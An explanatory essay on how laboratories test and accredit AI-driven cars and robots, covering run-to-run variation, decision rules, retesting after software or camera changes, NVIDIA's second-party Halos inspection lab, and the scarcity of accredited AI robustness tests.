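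Two laboratories that measure different distances for the same car could both be right, because the car may have behaved differently. A neural network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same image, but no two runs produce the same images. If the distance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.20 m, a difference of 0.30 m between two single runs is not unusual. Laboratories should therefore compare averages over many runs and include this variation in the uncertainty. To find the source of a disagreement, they can check the track measurements with a car that brakes at a programmed point, and check the data processing by running a fixed network on a shared set of recordings.

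Because results vary between runs, a decision rule for a single distance is also incomplete. Suppose the car stops 0.60 m before the dummy on average, with the same standard deviation of 0.20 m. The true gap is then less than 0.20 m in about 2% of runs. If the laboratory requires five passes in five runs, this car passes 86% of the time under simple acceptance but only 52% of the time with the 0.15 m guard band. The rule should state whether the limit applies to every run, to the average or to a minimum share of runs. More accurate instruments do not remove the need to make that choice or to do enough runs to find rare failures.

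*Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Australian accreditation body NATA, points out that systems that continue to learn can give different outputs for the same input over time. A laboratory therefore has to switch learning off during the test or save the system's state before each run. Otherwise, its first and last runs may test two different systems.

Some verdicts also rest on judgement. It may be unclear whether a robot has put a mug "on the shelf" if the handle hangs over the edge. UKAS describes a comparable case in which an inspector classifies how far a fabric has faded. The laboratory cannot calculate an uncertainty for a rating such as "moderate", but it can measure the test conditions and check the inspector against samples whose correct ratings are known. In the UKAS example, the inspector's error rate in such checks is below 0.5%. A robot laboratory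 could check its scorers in the same way, using video clips for which a panel has agreed the correct verdicts. To support an error rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence, a scorer would have to judge about 600 clips without a mistake.

The test conditions also need a decision rule. In another UKAS example, a thread has to hold a load of 10 N, and the laboratory can measure the load to within 0.1 N, so it applies 10.1 N to make it very probable that the true load is at least 10 N. A laboratory whose fog chamber has an uncertainty of 10% could likewise aim for visibility of 45 m in order to claim that a car passed in fog with visibility of 50 m or less.

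Cybersecurity laboratories already face similar problems, because their tools change quickly and many of their verdicts depend on expert judgement. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026) describes one in Tunisia that is accredited under ISO/IEC 17025. Its procedure for checking results used the normalised error, although the results were passes and fails with no numerical uncertainty. When the laboratory introduced structured decision rules and linked each verdict to its evidence, 37 verdicts changed from "inconclusive" to "pass".

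Clear rules probably made those verdicts more consistent, but the study does not show that the verdicts were correct. Since all 37 became passes, an outside assessor would want to know whether the laboratory had found new evidence or only adopted a more lenient rule. A robot laboratory that rewrites its definition of success after watching the videos would raise the same doubt.

A buyer may be unable to compare results even from well-run laboratories. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 74 publications and surveyed 128 practitioners, found that robustness evaluations differ in their perturbations, severity levels, data, metrics and pass criteria. The paper also distinguishes a test, which produces observations, from an audit, which judges whether those observations are sufficient for a particular claim. Accreditation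 under ISO/IEC 17025 supports the test, but a laboratory that measures braking accurately in light rain may still provide no evidence about braking in heavy rain.

### When a result stops applying

A correct test result remains true of the car that the laboratory tested, but it can lose its value as evidence about the cars on the road the next day if the manufacturer sends out new software. Owotogbe and colleagues list changes in the data, the model and the conditions of use as reasons why robustness evidence goes out of date. Checking what has changed is better than relying on a fixed expiry date, because a two-year-old result for an unchanged machine may be better evidence than last month's result for a network that has since been replaced.

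The table suggests what to repeat after three common changes to the braking car.

| Change | Results that usually still apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Brake and tyre tests, measurements of the sensors alone | All perception tests, and closed-loop tests across the ODD |
| Weights stored with fewer digits | The same | Comparison of old and new outputs on the same recordings, processing time, mathematical proofs, track runs with the smallest margins |
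| Moved camera | Brake tests, bench tests of the camera | Alignment, distance estimates, hidden pedestrians, rain and dirt on the cover, then closed-loop tests |

New weights require the most work because a network can improve on average and still fail in new cases. If the new network detects 45 pedestrians that the old one missed but misses 35 that the old one detected, its average improves. But if many of those 35 are children, the earlier evidence about children no longer applies. The laboratory should therefore compare the two networks case by case.

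Reduced precision usually changes each output only slightly, but a slight change can matter near a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.50 and a detector's confidence in a pedestrian falls from 0.52 to 0.49, the detector no longer reports the pedestrian. Replaying old recordings through both versions is an easy way to find such cases. If the new version first detects an object later than the old one did in any recording, the team should repeat the matching track tests. If many outputs change, the team should treat the new version like a retrained network.

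Moving a camera can invalidate test results even if the software is unchanged. Suppose a redesign lowers the camera from 1.3 m to 1.2 m and nobody updates the height setting. Software that estimates distance from where a pedestrian's feet appear in the image will then report 28.4 m for someone who is 26.2 m away. Correcting the setting fixes this error, but the lower camera may also collect more spray and have a worse view over parked cars.

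Repeating every test after every update would be safest, but it could delay urgent repairs. A manufacturer and its laboratory can agree in advance which changes require which tests. The plan should include some randomly chosen tests whose results nobody expects the change to affect, since engineers cannot always predict what retraining will do.

A result can also lapse because of a mistake in the laboratory. Suppose a technician discovers in March that the positioning system has overstated every stopping distance by 0.12 m since January. A car with a recorded distance of 0.40 m actually stopped at 0.28 m and would no longer pass with the guard band. The laboratory has to trace all the affected results, which it can do only if its records show which instrument it used for each run. It also has to inform its customers and, if necessary, withdraw reports. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis*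 (2026) describes the equivalent duties for inspection bodies.

### NVIDIA inspects systems built with NVIDIA products

NVIDIA sells computers and software for automated cars and robots. Its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab examines products that other companies build with that hardware and software. ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited the laboratory on 2 January 2025 (*Certificate of Accreditation*, 2025). In June 2025 ANAB (2025) announced an extension of the accreditation to robots and to industrial and farm machinery. In June 2026 ANAB (2026) presented the laboratory as its first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI systems. The current certificate expires on 2 January 2027.

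The certificate classifies the laboratory as a "Type C (second party) body" under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020. In that edition, Type A bodies are independent of the companies that design, make, supply or use the products they inspect. Type B bodies inspect only for their own organisation. Type C bodies may belong to a company with an interest in the products and also inspect for other organisations, provided they have safeguards.

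The 2026 edition replaces the three types with "Type A" and "Type non-A", according to European Accreditation, and inspection bodies have until March 2029 to adopt it. NATA summarises the safeguards for Type non-A: the company must separate responsibility for inspection from its other activities, and the same person may not design and inspect the same item unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it. NVIDIA's laboratory will be Type non-A unless the company changes its structure.

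It makes sense for NVIDIA to do these inspections because its engineers know how its chips and software can fail and can recognise when a partner has connected them incorrectly. An outside inspector might need months to learn the same details and might not get access to confidential designs. ANAB has also assessed the laboratory's competence and safeguards, which a customer could not easily do. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* makes clear that final certification by an outside agency is a separate step.

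The main objection is that NVIDIA earns money when its partners' products reach the market. An inspector who finds a serious problem may delay a customer's launch, and the problem may lie in NVIDIA's own component. For example, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety*, Agility is building NVIDIA's computer and safety software into the system its humanoid robot Digit uses to detect people, and will also take part in the inspection programme. Separating the inspectors from the designers reduces this conflict, but both still work for NVIDIA.

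The scope is also narrower than the announcements suggest. All 11 entries are document reviews, nine of them against NVIDIA's own manuals or requirements. One entry, based on ISO/PAS 8800, covers the use of AI in safety functions. An inspector can check whether a partner has documented robustness tests as that specification requires, but the scope does not include running such tests. NVIDIA labels products that pass "Halos Certified", which buyers could easily mistake for product certification under ISO/IEC 17065.

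A second-party body is not independent, even if it is competent, although an NVIDIA executive quoted by ANAB in 2025 called the evaluation "rigorous, independent". The inspection is useful evidence that a partner has integrated NVIDIA's components correctly. To assess a claim that a robot detects people in poor light, a buyer should ask who ran the tests described in the documents and whether that laboratory had a stake in the outcome.

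### Is any AI robustness test accredited?

Several accredited bodies have AI in their names or scopes, but the activities this covers vary widely. Malaysia's national laboratory accreditation scheme, SAMM (2026), lists AI among "emerging technologies" in the scope it issued to a software laboratory. The entries are for static tests, which examine software without running it, and document reviews, both of which follow general software standards.

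The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility in Poland received ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation in June 2026. The accreditation covers the cybersecurity of connected consumer products, such as whether their passwords and updates are safe, according to NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026). Another Polish laboratory belongs to an institute for AI and cybersecurity, but its accreditation dates to 1999, long before today's neural networks, according to the Polish Centre for Accreditation's *Accreditation Certificate of Testing Laboratory* (2025).

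Asia Business Daily reports that a South Korean laboratory added ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring the performance of machine learning, to its scope. Such a method can measure how often a classifier is right on a given dataset. A robustness test would also have to specify the perturbation, its severity and the acceptable drop in performance.

None of these entries is a test of how well an AI system maintains its performance when conditions change. They are only a few examples, so an accredited robustness test may exist elsewhere. Its absence here is unsurprising, because accreditation bodies assess laboratories for particular methods, and the published ISO/IEC documents on robustness do not contain a complete test for a car or robot.

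In biometrics, which includes face recognition, a laboratory can be accredited for an agreed test method. Biometric Update reports that the laboratory BixeLab obtained American accreditation for ISO/IEC 19795-10, a standard for testing whether biometric systems work equally well for different groups of people. Like robustness testing, this test examines how a system's performance varies, but it has a published procedure that an accreditation body can assess.

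ISO/IEC 17025 allows laboratories to seek accreditation for methods they have developed and validated themselves, so they do not have to wait for a complete international standard. One such method might measure when a car first detects a dummy in fog of a stated density. Accreditation would show buyers that the method had been assessed, but other laboratories might use different fog, dummies and limits.

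Common rules for AI testing could follow the example of IT security, where ISO/IEC TS 23532-1 adds requirements for security evaluations to ISO/IEC 17025. According to iTeh Standards, it forbids evaluators to assess a product they helped to develop. A similar supplement for AI could require laboratories to identify the exact network tested, check human scorers against agreed examples, report variation between runs and state which changes would require a new test.
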